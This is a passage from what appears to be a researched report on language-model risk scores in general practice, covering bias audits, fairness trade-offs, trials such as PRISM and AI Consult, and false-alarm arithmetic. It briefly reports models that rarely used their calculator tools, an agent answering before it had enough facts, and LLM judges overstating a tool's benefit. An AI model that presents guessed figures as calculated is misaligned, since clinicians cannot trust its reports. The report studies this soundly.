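Newer language models can write and run code or call a calculator, so some of the case for a separate pipeline may be out of date. Without tools, models do badly on MedCalc-Bench, where the 61 models tested in *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) averaged 44%. Much of the difficulty is remembering the formula. When Krohn-Grimberghe put the formula in the prompt, one mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, improved from 52% to about 82%. Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated that GPT-5.2-Thinking could reach 95% to 97% with search and other tools.

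A capable model with a code tool can also match a pipeline. Zhong and colleagues combined a small extraction model with calculators that GPT-5.5 had written in advance, and got 86.7% of the answers right, compared with 69.5% for the small model alone. They also cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a general code tool, a difference too small to mean anything. Of their system's 146 errors, 80 came from extraction and 66 from the calculators, so the reliability of code depends on how well it has been tested.

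This is a reason to prefer calculators that people have written and checked. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared 22 of these with programs that language models wrote anew for each patient. Given the correct inputs, the checked calculators were right in all 440 cases they covered, and the better model's programs were right in 98.6%. There is little reason to accept even that small error rate for a formula as common as QRISK3, whose developers have already published the code.

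Vera Zúñiga made the closest comparison, testing his pipeline against Claude Opus 5.5 working as an agent that could ask questions and run the calculator itself. With a perfect simulated clinician, the agent was right in 99.6% of cases and the pipeline in 99.4%. When the clinician sometimes gave wrong or incomplete answers, the agent's accuracy fell to 83.5% and the pipeline's to 87.0%. The agent also answered before it had enough facts to determine the category in 2.7% of cases, which the pipeline never did. On messy notes the agent did slightly better, mainly because the pipeline used a smaller model to read them.

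Models do not always use the tools they have. In *MedMCP-Calc*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a patient database and a code tool but did not tell them which formula to use. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 34% of the calculations right, and GPT-5 ran code only about once every 17 tasks. Later models may well do better, but a GP who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether it came from a calculator or the model guessed it.

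Software can remove that doubt by displaying only risks that come from an approved calculator and storing the inputs with each result. An agent that follows this rule is already an extraction pipeline. The remaining choice between one capable model and several simpler parts depends mostly on cost and ease of checking.

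## Whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of patients

A risk score can be accurate on average and still be wrong more often for one group of patients than for another. This can happen with any score, including a conventional formula, if the outcome its developers chose reflects illness better in some groups than in others, or if some groups' records have more gaps. A particular concern with language models is that they may have learned associations between illness and race, sex or income from their training text.

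### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-known case of unequal error involved a commercial algorithm that was not a language model. American health systems used it to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and test results.

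The health system automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

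The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's healthcare costs, which it did about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' need, and a calibration check against cost would not have revealed the problem.

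The researchers also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black patients among the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

UnitedHealth, which made the algorithm, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted a mix of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped the company would include such changes in a future release. New York regulators told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The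 company defended its product. Another supplier, Milliman, applied the same definition of bias to two of its own models in 2020 and reported no sign of bias.

A later US rule on discrimination in healthcare (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on decision support tools. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that it covers even triage flowcharts. Fierce Healthcare reports that providers must take steps to find out whether their tools use information about race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. That check alone would have missed the racial bias in the cost algorithm, because race was not among its inputs. A federal court has since struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but the US health department said in June that the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026).

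Language-model scores could repeat the mistake of treating use of care as a measure of illness. Emergency admissions, a common prediction target in British practices, depend partly on how easily a patient can get other care. Transformers such as SurvivEHR learn partly from prescriptions and tests, which reflect who receives care as well as who is ill. If a GP asks a general-purpose model which patients are "high risk" without naming an outcome, the GP cannot tell what the answer measures.

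### Gaps in some patients' records

Suppose two groups of 100 women all have the same risk factors as the 55-year-old smoker, including a mother who had an early heart attack. The coded record includes this family history for 80 women in the first group and 50 in the second. QRISK3 gives a risk of 11% with the family history and about 7% without it, so 20 women in the first group and 50 in the second score below the 10% treatment threshold, although all 200 have the same risk.

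The hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues suggest how such gaps could arise. Black patients had more active illnesses than White patients (1.9 against 1.2) and nearly twice as many emergency visits, but fewer outpatient visits a year (4.3 against 4.9). With fewer routine visits, clinicians have fewer chances to record a symptom or a family history. This evidence is indirect and comes from insured American patients, so it does not show how uneven British GP records are.

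A language model could narrow the gap by finding facts in letters and notes. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled missing data better than conventional machine learning did in emergency triage. But no model can recover a family history that was never discussed, so software that prompts someone to ask when it is missing would help more of the women in the second group.

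### Associations learned from text

Researchers look for these associations by writing a case, changing only the patient's stated background, and comparing the model's answers. In the largest test of this kind, published in *Nature Medicine*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, reports in its summary *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* that the models occasionally changed their advice when only the background changed. They recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

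Recommending more intervention for some groups can also harm them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The models also directed patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care or invasive procedures more often. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported these differences.

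Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked about risk directly. They put 78 prompts to seven chatbots, three times each, for a total of 1,638 answers. Most prompts described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, such as race or family income, stated that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. When both children had the same risk factor, such as a poor diet, the models gave these answers:

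| Comparison | Answers that named the second child as at higher risk |
|---|---|
| High-income and low-income | 40 of 42 |
| White and Hispanic or Latino | 33 of 42 |
| White and Black | 29 of 42 |

ChatGPT never named the Black child, while DeepSeek and Gemini did so in all six topics. The models also disagreed about whether urban or rural children had the higher risk, and 52% of these answers changed when the researchers gave both children the same risk factor.

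These answers are hard to judge because obesity is more common among low-income children, and among Black and Hispanic children in the United States. QRISK3 uses ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation, so a risk estimate that changes with a patient's background isn't necessarily wrong. It should change by the right amount, and checking that requires outcome data. Race should make no difference, however, to an estimate of how urgent a broken leg is.

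In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how language models rate urgency. They added one line about a child's background to 352 emergency department cases and told the models to ignore such information. Depending on the model, lines about race or language changed between 5% and 72% of the urgency ratings. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the researchers trained it on triage cases rated by nurses.

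| Line added | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Trained: less urgent | Trained: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Adding the word "White" changed 16% of the original model's ratings, so most of the changes after a line about race show sensitivity to any added text. Only the difference between the rows for Black and White children could indicate racial bias, and it is small. The difference for housing is large. Training made the model much steadier, but it still responded to clinical facts and raised the urgency of every case when the researchers added a seizure. However, nurses' ratings can be biased, and a model that learns from them could make the same errors consistently.

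Many models also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured this variation and compared it with the effect of changing the patient's race or sex. They tested a panel of 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 written cases of pain, stating the patient's identity outright or suggesting it through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in this panel showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Pain severity ratings were equivalent across groups to within one point out of ten.

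The results for opioids were less precise, and a smaller part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

The prompt may also affect whether accuracy differs between groups. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases with known diagnoses. With a basic prompt, accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons, and in four of them it was lower for Black patients. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, no significant differences remained.

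These tests give good evidence that some models respond to a patient's background when they should not, but they do not support a general claim that current models favour White patients. A practice would have to test the model and prompt it plans to use, on the task it plans to use them for. In an extraction pipeline, learned associations have less influence on the score because the formula fixes how much each input counts, but the model could still misread some groups' notes more often than others'.

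Tests on invented or altered cases also cannot show which real patients receive wrong scores. Markus and Seinen examined this in the Dutch GP records, where outcomes were known. For dementia, they found that the language model had lower rates of both correct and false alarms in women, while the logistic regression had lower rates of both in men.

### Why a score cannot pass every fairness test

One test of fairness is whether, in every group, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk of a heart attack go on to have one. Another is whether error rates, such as the share of future heart attacks that the score misses, are the same in every group. In general, a score cannot pass both tests when the true rates of the outcome differ between groups.

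Suppose a score has only two values, 5% and 20%, and clinicians act on scores of 10% or more. The two groups below have 1,000 patients each, and the score is perfectly calibrated in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a score of 20% | 200 | 600 |
| Of these, patients who have the event | 40 | 120 |
| Patients with a score of 5% | 800 | 400 |
| Of these, patients who have the event | 40 | 20 |
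| True rate in the whole group | 8% | 14% |
| Share of events flagged | 50% | 86% |
| Share of patients without the event who are flagged | 17% | 56% |

The score misses half of the events in group A but only 14% in group B, where it also gives far more false alarms. The error rates differ because group B contains more high-risk patients. Nobody has treated the groups differently, and a given score means the same risk in both.

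The link between these measures is

false-alarm rate = sensitivity × p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Here p is the true rate in the group, PPV is the positive predictive value, and sensitivity is the share of events flagged. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different true rates, their false-alarm rates must differ. The exception is a score with no false alarms, but no real risk score achieves this.

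A practice could find 86% of events in group A by also flagging about 570 of the group's 800 patients with a 5% risk. But it would then offer them treatment while offering none to patients in group B with the same risk. The false-alarm rate in group A would also rise to 76%, well above group B's.

The choice of test should therefore depend on how clinicians will use the score. When patients weigh a stated risk against the side effects of statins, calibration in each group matters most, especially near the 10% threshold. In a program that looks for undiagnosed cancer, a missed case may do the most harm, so the share of cancers missed in each group matters more. Either test can mislead if it uses the wrong outcome, as a calibration check against cost would have done for the care-management algorithm.

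### Comparing the errors with present care

Supporters can reply that doctors and existing formulas also make unequal errors. Young and Matthews cite an emergency department study in which women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of the women and 67% of the men received pain relief. They also cite a study in which half of the White medical students and trainee doctors believed myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave lower pain ratings to a Black patient. The calibration of PREVENT, an existing formula, varied between ethnic groups in California.

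This is a good answer to anyone who would reject language models for being biased while accepting present care without checking it, but it is a weaker argument for using them. One model could repeat the same error in thousands of practices, whereas doctors' errors vary. But a developer can test a model on millions of records and correct it, which nobody can do with a doctor's judgement. Correcting the cost algorithm reduced its bias by 84%.

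Practices also cannot assume that clinicians will correct an unfair score. In the programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, primary care doctors helped decide which patients to enrol, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level had been chosen.

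To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare present care, an existing formula and the language-model score on the same patients, measuring missed cases, false alarms and calibration in each group. They should also compare the decisions clinicians make after seeing each score. The outcome would need to depend as little as possible on access to care, such as death or a blood test given to everyone, because otherwise a patient whose illness was never diagnosed would be counted as healthy.

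Such a study would have to be large. At the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 290 cases in each group to detect that a score finds 80% of cases in one group but only 70% in another. If a minority group makes up 5% of a practice of 10,000 patients, and 2% of that group have the outcome, the practice has only 10 cases in the group. The study would need about 29 practices like this, and more if it also examined men and women separately within the group.

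## What trials show about care and patients' health

To find out whether a risk score improves patients' health, researchers have to give it to some practices and not others, then compare patients' outcomes. Few have done so. The Strategy Unit (2021), an NHS analysis team, noted how rarely anyone reports whether a risk tool improved outcomes or reduced costs, and named a Welsh trial as an exception. That trial tested a conventional score, and emergency admissions rose when practices received it. Two later studies gave language-model advice to primary care workers in Kenya and Nigeria. Doctors who read the notes preferred those written with the model's help, but neither study found a clear improvement in patients' health or treatment.

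### The Welsh trial of PRISM

The PRISM software uses 37 items from hospital records, GP records and a measure of local deprivation to estimate each patient's chance of an emergency admission in the next year. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of PRISM at 32 practices with 230,099 patients. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice starts without the software and groups of practices receive it in random order until all have it.

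Each practice got two hours of training, a handbook, a help desk and access to two local GPs who knew the software. PRISM sorted patients into four groups, from the 80% at lowest risk to the 0.5% at highest risk. The trainers suggested home visits, appointments and team reviews for people at higher risk, but practices decided for themselves what to do.

Patients had about 0.16 emergency admissions a year without PRISM. With PRISM, the rate was 0.005 higher after adjustment, or about 36 extra admissions a year at an average practice in the trial. Snooks and colleagues describe this as a rise of 1%, while NIHR, the public body that funded the trial, puts it at about 3%. The 3% is 0.005 divided by 0.16. The 1% comes from an analysis of the logarithm of one plus the admission rate, so it is not a percentage change in the number of admissions. Using that scale keeps a few patients with very many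 admissions from dominating the result.

Healthcare costs rose by £76 per patient per year, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of £46 to £106. Running PRISM accounted for only 11p of this in the first year. An emergency admission in England cost about £2,400 on average at the time, so the 0.005 extra admissions per patient per year would account for only about £12. Most of the increase must have come from other care, and outpatient visits and GP contacts also rose.

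Snooks and colleagues found no evidence that PRISM benefited patients or the health service overall. The death rate did not change. In postal questionnaires, patients reported slightly lower satisfaction and better physical health when PRISM was in use, but no gain on a measure that combines physical and mental health. The physical health result is hard to trust because the patients at highest risk of admission had better physical scores than those at lowest risk.

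PRISM had a C statistic of 0.749, similar to other tools for predicting emergency admissions, so a poor score was not the main problem. It underestimated the highest risks and overestimated the lowest, but practices mostly used it to pick out the highest-ranked patients, which does not require accurate percentages.

### How eight logins per practice could raise admissions

Staff logged in to PRISM only 260 times during the trial, or about eight times per practice. This understates how much they used it, because most practices printed a list of high-risk patients and worked from that. The Welsh health service was paying practices to identify and review the 0.5% of patients at highest risk, about 36 people at an average practice, and the trial practices did not have to start this work until they had PRISM. The trial therefore tested the software together with paid reviews, and cannot separate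 their effects.

Snooks and colleagues suggest that the lists alerted GPs to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. One GP told the trial's interviewers that the practice had called patients in to plan their care, then admitted some because they looked unwell. If this explanation is right, some of the extra admissions may have been good care, although they did not measurably reduce deaths.

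The results for the four risk groups fit this explanation only partly.

| Risk group | Admissions per patient per year without PRISM | Adjusted change with PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 0.06 | +0.002 |
| Next 15% | 0.29 | +0.053 |
| Next 4.5% | 1.07 | −0.035 |
| Highest 0.5% | 3.48 | −0.063 |

The average number of admissions fell slightly in the highest-risk group, which should account for the overall rise if GPs were admitting more of the patients on their lists. Most of the rise came from the next 15%, few of whom practices were paid to review. On the logarithmic scale, the highest-risk group had the largest increase. Both results can be true if more of these patients went into hospital at least once while fewer went in very often. NIHR's figures support the idea that more went in at least once, since 55.4% of the group had an emergency admission with PRISM and 44.7% without it.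 The lists may well have changed who went into hospital, but they do not easily explain 36 extra admissions per practice.

GPs who spent time on listed patients may also have had less time for everyone else, which could have raised admissions among people at medium risk. Patients who received extra attention may have become more worried about their health and sought emergency care themselves.

The rise may also have little to do with PRISM. In a stepped-wedge trial, the period with the software always comes later than the period without it. The researchers followed a fixed group of patients for 20 months, as they grew older and some became sicker. The analysis adjusted for season and long-term trend, but a small error in that adjustment would look like an effect of PRISM, and 0.005 admissions a year is a small effect. The confidence intervals also seem very narrow for a trial that randomised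 only 11 groups of practices.

The trial is therefore stronger evidence that PRISM failed to reduce admissions than that it increased them. NIHR suggests that staff used the tool too little, had too few community services to offer, or focused on too few patients. Plans to give the practices more access to community teams fell through. A language model that displayed the same risk during an ordinary consultation might solve the problem of low use, but it would not give staff more community services to offer.

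### Two English studies without published results

The same research group has a follow-up study, PRISMATIC 2, to find out whether the Welsh result also holds in England. Under the protocol by Kingston and colleagues, the researchers will use national data to compare admissions before and after risk software arrived in each of more than 200 local areas. They will also interview 48 practice staff about whether they changed how they decide on admissions, and ask patients whether they want to hear their scores. The study is not randomised, but the software arrived on different dates in different areas, which should help to separate its effect from national trends. Funding ran until July 2025, and the project's web page, PRIME Centre Wales' *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, still lists its outputs as "to follow".

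ERICA, a randomised trial of cancer risk flags, tests a use of risk scores closer to the one supporters find most promising. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), sets a target of 530 English practices, half of them with the software. A prompt appears when a patient's estimated risk of any of six cancers reaches 2%. The main outcome is the share of these cancers that doctors diagnose at stage 1 or 2, when a cure is likely. The ERICA team hoped for an increase of 4% to 5% in early-stage diagnoses, according to a recruitment notice (ERICA study, 2022).

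The share of cancers diagnosed early can be misleading on its own, because it rises if GPs find more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, even though nobody lives longer as a result. The researchers will also compare survival at 30 days and one year, and later at five years. They will also count referrals and scans to estimate how much extra work the prompts create.

ERICA's registry entry gives December 2025 as the intended publication date but lists no results, and Cancer Research UK's *A trial assessing at the usefulness of electronic tools* says only that the charity hopes to add them. The trial's software reads coded symptoms and blood tests, so it would miss the 61-year-old woman's three symptoms, which appear only in written notes. If the trial finds no benefit, supporters of language models could reasonably blame such gaps, but they would need another trial to show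 that filling them helps.

### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

AI Consult reads a patient's record while the clinician is writing it and warns of possible mistakes. Its language model, GPT-4o, gives a green, yellow or red signal with a reason and a suggested action. AI Consult is not a risk score, because the colours show how serious a possible mistake is and do not correspond to any stated probability.

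Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The clinics belong to Penda Health and rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

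Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two doctors then judged whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. Treatment failures included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Neither the assistants nor the doctors knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officer had AI Consult, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not) were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm.

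### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI Consult, but the adjusted result favours working with it, probably because the two groups of patients attended different mixes of clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers, who each saw about 90 patients, and the officers in the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

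This matters if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, for example because their patients are more ill. Suppose there are just two clinics, with these results:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 failures in 1,000 patients (0.9%) | 36 failures in 3,000 patients (1.2%) |
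| Both clinics | 99 failures in 4,000 patients (2.5%) | 76 failures in 4,000 patients (1.9%) |

At each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool. The overall rate is higher with the tool only because three quarters of the patients in the tool group attended clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis would show the benefit because it compares patients within each clinic before combining the results.

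Agweyu and colleagues do not give the failure rate at each clinic, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. Their estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall result, which makes that count less impressive.

The adjusted result, from the trial's main analysis, is the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Only 31 patients went into hospital or died, 14 of them in the AI Consult group, and comparing such rare events reliably would require a far larger trial. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the other, which adds a small uncertainty because the difference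 is noticeable when each group had only about 100 failures.

### Better notes without clearly better health

AI Consult had a much clearer effect on written records. Doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But officers could copy the model's suggestions straight into the record, so a better note does not always mean that the patient received different care.

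The trial found no clear difference between the groups in antibiotic use for fever, malaria drug use or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the language model's cost of 4 cents per patient. The researchers had not planned this cost comparison in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

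The trial came closest to risk stratification in its figures on type 2 diabetes. Clinical officers classed 50% of assessed patients as at risk with AI Consult and 54% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that some patients were not classed as at risk with AI Consult because the model recognised that they already had diabetes. In both groups, only about one in 20 of the patients at risk had a diabetes test. Identifying these patients more accurately would have achieved little unless the clinics also tested more of them.

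An earlier study at the same clinics seemed more encouraging. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The research team included staff from Penda Health and OpenAI, who had an interest in a good result. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, which suggests that installing such software is not enough.

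Both studies found better notes and no clear difference in how patients fared, so they agree more than their headline results suggest. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult told callers they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The size of the error reductions helps to explain this. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool. Yet fewer than 5% of patients reported still feeling unwell. Most errors that reviewers find in notes evidently do not cause trouble soon afterwards, perhaps because many infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes. If the later trial's best estimate is right, clinicians would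 need to use AI Consult for about 200 patients to prevent one treatment failure.

Korom and colleagues also had language models check the notes for errors, and the models found a larger benefit than the doctors did. Treatment errors fell by 22% according to GPT-4.1, compared with 13% according to the doctors. A developer who used a language model to judge another model's effect on care could therefore overstate the benefit.

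### The Nigerian study: notes, doctors and laboratory tests

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's comments improved the plans that community health workers wrote for patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The health workers, who had a three-year diploma, saw 660 patients. They wrote a plan for each patient, received the model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient, because someone who only reads a note cannot tell what the health worker failed to ask or see. The doctor decided on the treatment and later rated both versions of the plan. The model's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study measured the quality of plans rather than patients' health.

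The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after receiving the model's advice, and after 95% of visits they said that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered that share by only about one percentage point. It slightly reduced the share of plans that left out a needed medicine, but it also led to more tests that the doctors thought were of little use.

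Academic doctors reviewed the notes of 59 patients without seeing the patients. The researchers had selected these patients because the clinic doctor had judged the original plan especially harmful or had rated the two versions very differently.

| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error before the advice | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors reading notes, 59 patients | 63% | 16 points lower |
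| Clinic doctors, the same 59 patients | 93% | 4 points lower, possibly chance |
| Clinic doctors, 450 patients | 64% | 1 point lower, possibly chance |

The contrast within the 59 patients is inconclusive because the clinic doctors' result is too uncertain to rule out a sizeable benefit. Their result for all 450 patients is more precise and makes an improvement of more than about four points unlikely.

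The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model often suggested more care, and the academic doctors gave the revised plans more credit for this than the clinic doctors did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have known more about the future risks, or that the clinic doctors, having met the patients, expected less from more aggressive treatment. A similar disagreement could arise over any preventive risk score, because its benefits may appear long after the visit an assessor is judging.

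To check the plans without relying on anyone's opinion, the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, then compared the results with the tests in each plan. After the advice, health workers planned 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and one test of each kind would have been positive. That is about 4% of the added anaemia tests, compared with about 11% in the researchers' own, broader testing. Health workers also dropped 31 malaria tests, one of which would have been positive. The advice did not significantly improve the match between patients' conditions and their treatment.

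The model suggested nearly four changes to each patient's plan. About 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, and 35% would have taken it further away. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking useful advice. Incomplete notes explain part of the problem, but the model's advice improved only a little when the researchers gave it the doctor's own description of the patient.

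However, agreement with a doctor is an imperfect standard. The clinic doctors ordered no test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. Some suggestions that moved a plan away from the doctor's may have been right, but the laboratory results give little evidence that this happened often.

### What applies to richer countries and newer models

PRISM and the ERICA software use conventional formulas, while AI Consult and the Nigerian tool gave advice and warnings. None of the four used a language model to produce a calibrated risk score, so they are only indirect evidence for decisions about such scores.

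The Welsh result applies most directly when a practice uses a language model to choose patients for reviews that might prevent emergency admissions. A better ranking would help only if it identified patients whom the available services could keep out of hospital. The result is less relevant to an extraction pipeline that calculates QRISK3, because trials have already shown that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes. The main uncertainty there is whether more people who would benefit from statins start them and keep taking them.

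The Kenyan trial provides little evidence about long-term prevention in either rich or poor countries. Only 1.5% of its patients were over 55, about 60% had a fever or an infection, and follow-up lasted 14 days. Such a study could not have detected the benefit of a statin or an earlier cancer diagnosis.

It is also hard to say whether GPs in richer countries would benefit more or less from similar advice. They have more training than clinical officers or community health workers, so they may make fewer mistakes for software to catch and may be better at rejecting bad suggestions. On the other hand, Penda Health already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, which Agweyu and colleagues think left less room for improvement than at a typical Kenyan clinic.

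Richer health systems can offer more tests, referrals and hospital beds, so a warning is more likely to lead to useful treatment, but also to care the patient doesn't need. Either way, the software's price is a poor guide to the total cost. PRISM cost pennies per patient, while the care patients received after its introduction cost far more.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" that newer versions may well surpass. A stronger model could do better where bad advice was the problem, as it often was in Nigeria. It would help less with other problems. PRISM already ranked patients reasonably well, and the Kenyan clinics tested few of the people they had identified as at risk of diabetes. A newer model might also write even more convincing notes, which would make ratings of those notes a less reliable measure of whether patients benefited.

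## False alarms, ignored alerts and over-reliance

The health workers in the Nigerian study ignored some of the language model's good advice and accepted some of its bad advice. Researchers study these mistakes as alert fatigue and automation bias. Alert fatigue is paying less attention to alerts over time because many are false, trivial or repeated. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice when the evidence or one's own judgement should have overruled it. Both depend partly on how often the software is wrong, and most flags for a rare condition are false alarms even if the software is fairly accurate.

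### False alarms in a practice of 10,000 patients

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 patients in a practice have an undiagnosed condition. Software flags 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

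The positive predictive value is 80 out of 1,070, or 7.5%, so there are about 12 false alarms for every correct flag. A GP who checked ten flagged patients would have a 46% chance of finding no real case. Even with perfect sensitivity, the positive predictive value would rise only to 9.2%, because the false alarms would remain.

A value of 7.5% can still justify action. For cancer, it would be well above NICE's 3% threshold for an urgent referral. Action would be harder to defend if the next step were an invasive test for a mild disease.

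Higher specificity helps much more than higher sensitivity, but it usually means missing more cases, as happens when a developer achieves it by raising the threshold on the same score. The table compares an improved score, which still finds 80 cases, with the original score at a higher threshold. The figures for the original score assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the condition.

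| Specificity | False alarms | Improved score: cases found | Positive predictive value | Original score: cases found | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 80 | 7.5% | 80 | 7.5% |
| 95% | 495 | 80 | 14% | 68 | 12% |
| 99% | 99 | 80 | 45% | 42 | 30% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 80 | 89% | 17 | 63% |

Under this assumption, the original score has an AUROC of about 0.93, higher than most of the language models in the hospital studies achieved. Even so, cutting its false alarms from 990 to 99 would mean missing almost half of the cases it now finds.

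Screening for more conditions produces more false alarms. If the software looked for ten such conditions, it would raise 9,900 false flags. If its errors were independent, about 65% of the patients with none of the conditions would get at least one flag (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With 99% specificity, that share would fall to about 10%, but the software would still raise 990 false flags, as many as it would for one condition at 90% specificity. Real errors are not independent. Weight loss could set off flags for several cancers at once, so fewer patients would be flagged, but some would be flagged many times.

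### How often clinicians override alerts

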